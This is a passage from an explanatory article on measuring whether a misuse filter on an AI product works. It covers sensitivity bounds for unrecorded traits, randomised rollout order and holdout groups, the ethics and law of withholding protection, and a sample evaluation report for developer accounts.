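$$|\text{bias}| \le S\,\sqrt{C_Y^2\,C_D^2}.$$

Here $C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variation in changes that the trait would explain. $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which knowing the trait would raise the average odds of treatment. $S$ comes from the data and, in this example, is twice the standard deviation of the changes, or 40 flags.

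Suppose half the accounts belong to resellers, but the company doesn't record which ones. Resellers had a 60% chance of getting the filter, and other accounts had a 40% chance. The odds for the two groups are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.083. The odds are 1 when reseller status is unknown, so $C_D^2$ is 0.083. If reselling also explains 10% of the variation in changes, the bias is at most 3.7 flags. Reselling would have to explain about 91% of that variation to account for the whole estimate of −11.

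To judge whether such numbers are plausible, the evaluator can leave out a trait the company does record, such as account age, and calculate how strong it is. A missing trait that would have to be five times as strong as account age is implausible, provided the company records the traits that matter most. Bach and colleagues include the method in the `DoubleML` package for Python. The method needs no second pre-period, unlike bounds based on past departures from parallel trends. But it assumes accounts with the trait exist in both groups, so it can't cover a scam or an election confined to the treated country.

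### Randomising the order or holding a few accounts back

A company that hasn't started its rollout can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing the order at random. With forty regions, it could rank them by February misuse, pair neighbours in the ranking and toss a coin within each pair to decide which region goes first. Any scam or election is then equally likely to hit either group. The trends can still differ by chance, but the standard error accounts for that. Misuse can still move between regions, and the company still needs to keep its detector fixed.

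A holdout is a small random group that gets the safeguard later than everyone else. Suppose 2% of accounts misuse a product each month and a new filter would lower this to 1.5%. A company with a million accounts that held back 1% of them, or 10,000, would detect the difference about 95% of the time. A holdout also provides a control group for the last wave of a staged rollout, which would otherwise lack one.

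The main objection to the experiment is that the company knowingly leaves people without protection. Fraud victims are often not users, so they can't consent to it. In this example, about 50 additional accounts misuse the product during the month. A staged rollout already leaves many more accounts unprotected, and randomising its order adds no delay overall. The company may also be wrong that the filter helps, since it could block legitimate customers or teach fraudsters to evade detection.

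These replies are weaker when the harm is severe or the benefit is nearly certain. A company shouldn't hold back protection against child sexual abuse or support for users at risk of suicide just to get a better estimate. It can still compare two versions of the safeguard that both protect users, but it will learn only which version works better.

Another drawback of random order is that it delays help for some of the worst regions. In the first fraud example, the fifteen worst regions averaged 50 fraud-related conversations per 100,000 and all forty averaged 37.5. If the classifier prevents the same percentage of fraud everywhere and the regions have equal traffic, treating fifteen random regions would prevent a quarter less fraud on average than treating the fifteen worst. A reasonable compromise is to treat the few worst regions immediately and randomise the rest, though the estimate then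 applies only to the randomised regions.

Legal objections depend on the safeguard and the country. If a law requires an age check by a certain date, the company can't withhold it from anyone after that date, but it can randomise who gets it in the weeks before. Where no law requires the safeguard, someone harmed by an account without it might still sue and cite the company's decision to withhold it. Outside review, a written reason for the experiment and a fixed end date make that decision easier to defend but don't remove the risk.

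If the company's detector finds serious misuse in the holdout, the company should enforce its existing rules there as it does in the other group, and give the safeguard to any account that poses an immediate danger. The analysis should still count those accounts as part of the holdout, because moving them would make the holdout look safer than it was.

### A model report

For the developer accounts, a report of the evaluation could read as follows:

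> On 1 March the company turned on a misuse filter for 1,000 developer accounts and left it off for 1,000 others until May. Staff chose the accounts in late February after looking at recent flags and each account's longer record, but they followed no written rule. The same detector measured flags per 1,000 requests in February and April, and no earlier figures exist. The estimated reduction in misuse was 11 flags using difference-in-differences (95% interval 9.2 to 12.8) and 7 flags using a comparison of accounts with equal February misuse (4.9 to 9.1). Chance is very unlikely to explain the 4-flag difference between these estimates (standard error 0.65), so at least one of them is wrong. If either method's assumption holds, the reduction was between 4.9 and 12.8 flags. It was smaller than that if staff mainly chose accounts whose flags had just jumped. The filter had no effect only if the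 difference between the two groups would have shrunk from 16 flags to 5 without it. Malware requests, which the filter does not target, also fell by 2 flags more in the accounts with the filter, so part of the 11-flag reduction probably has another cause. The company has not checked whether blocked customers opened new accounts. It will choose the next accounts to get the filter by lottery.
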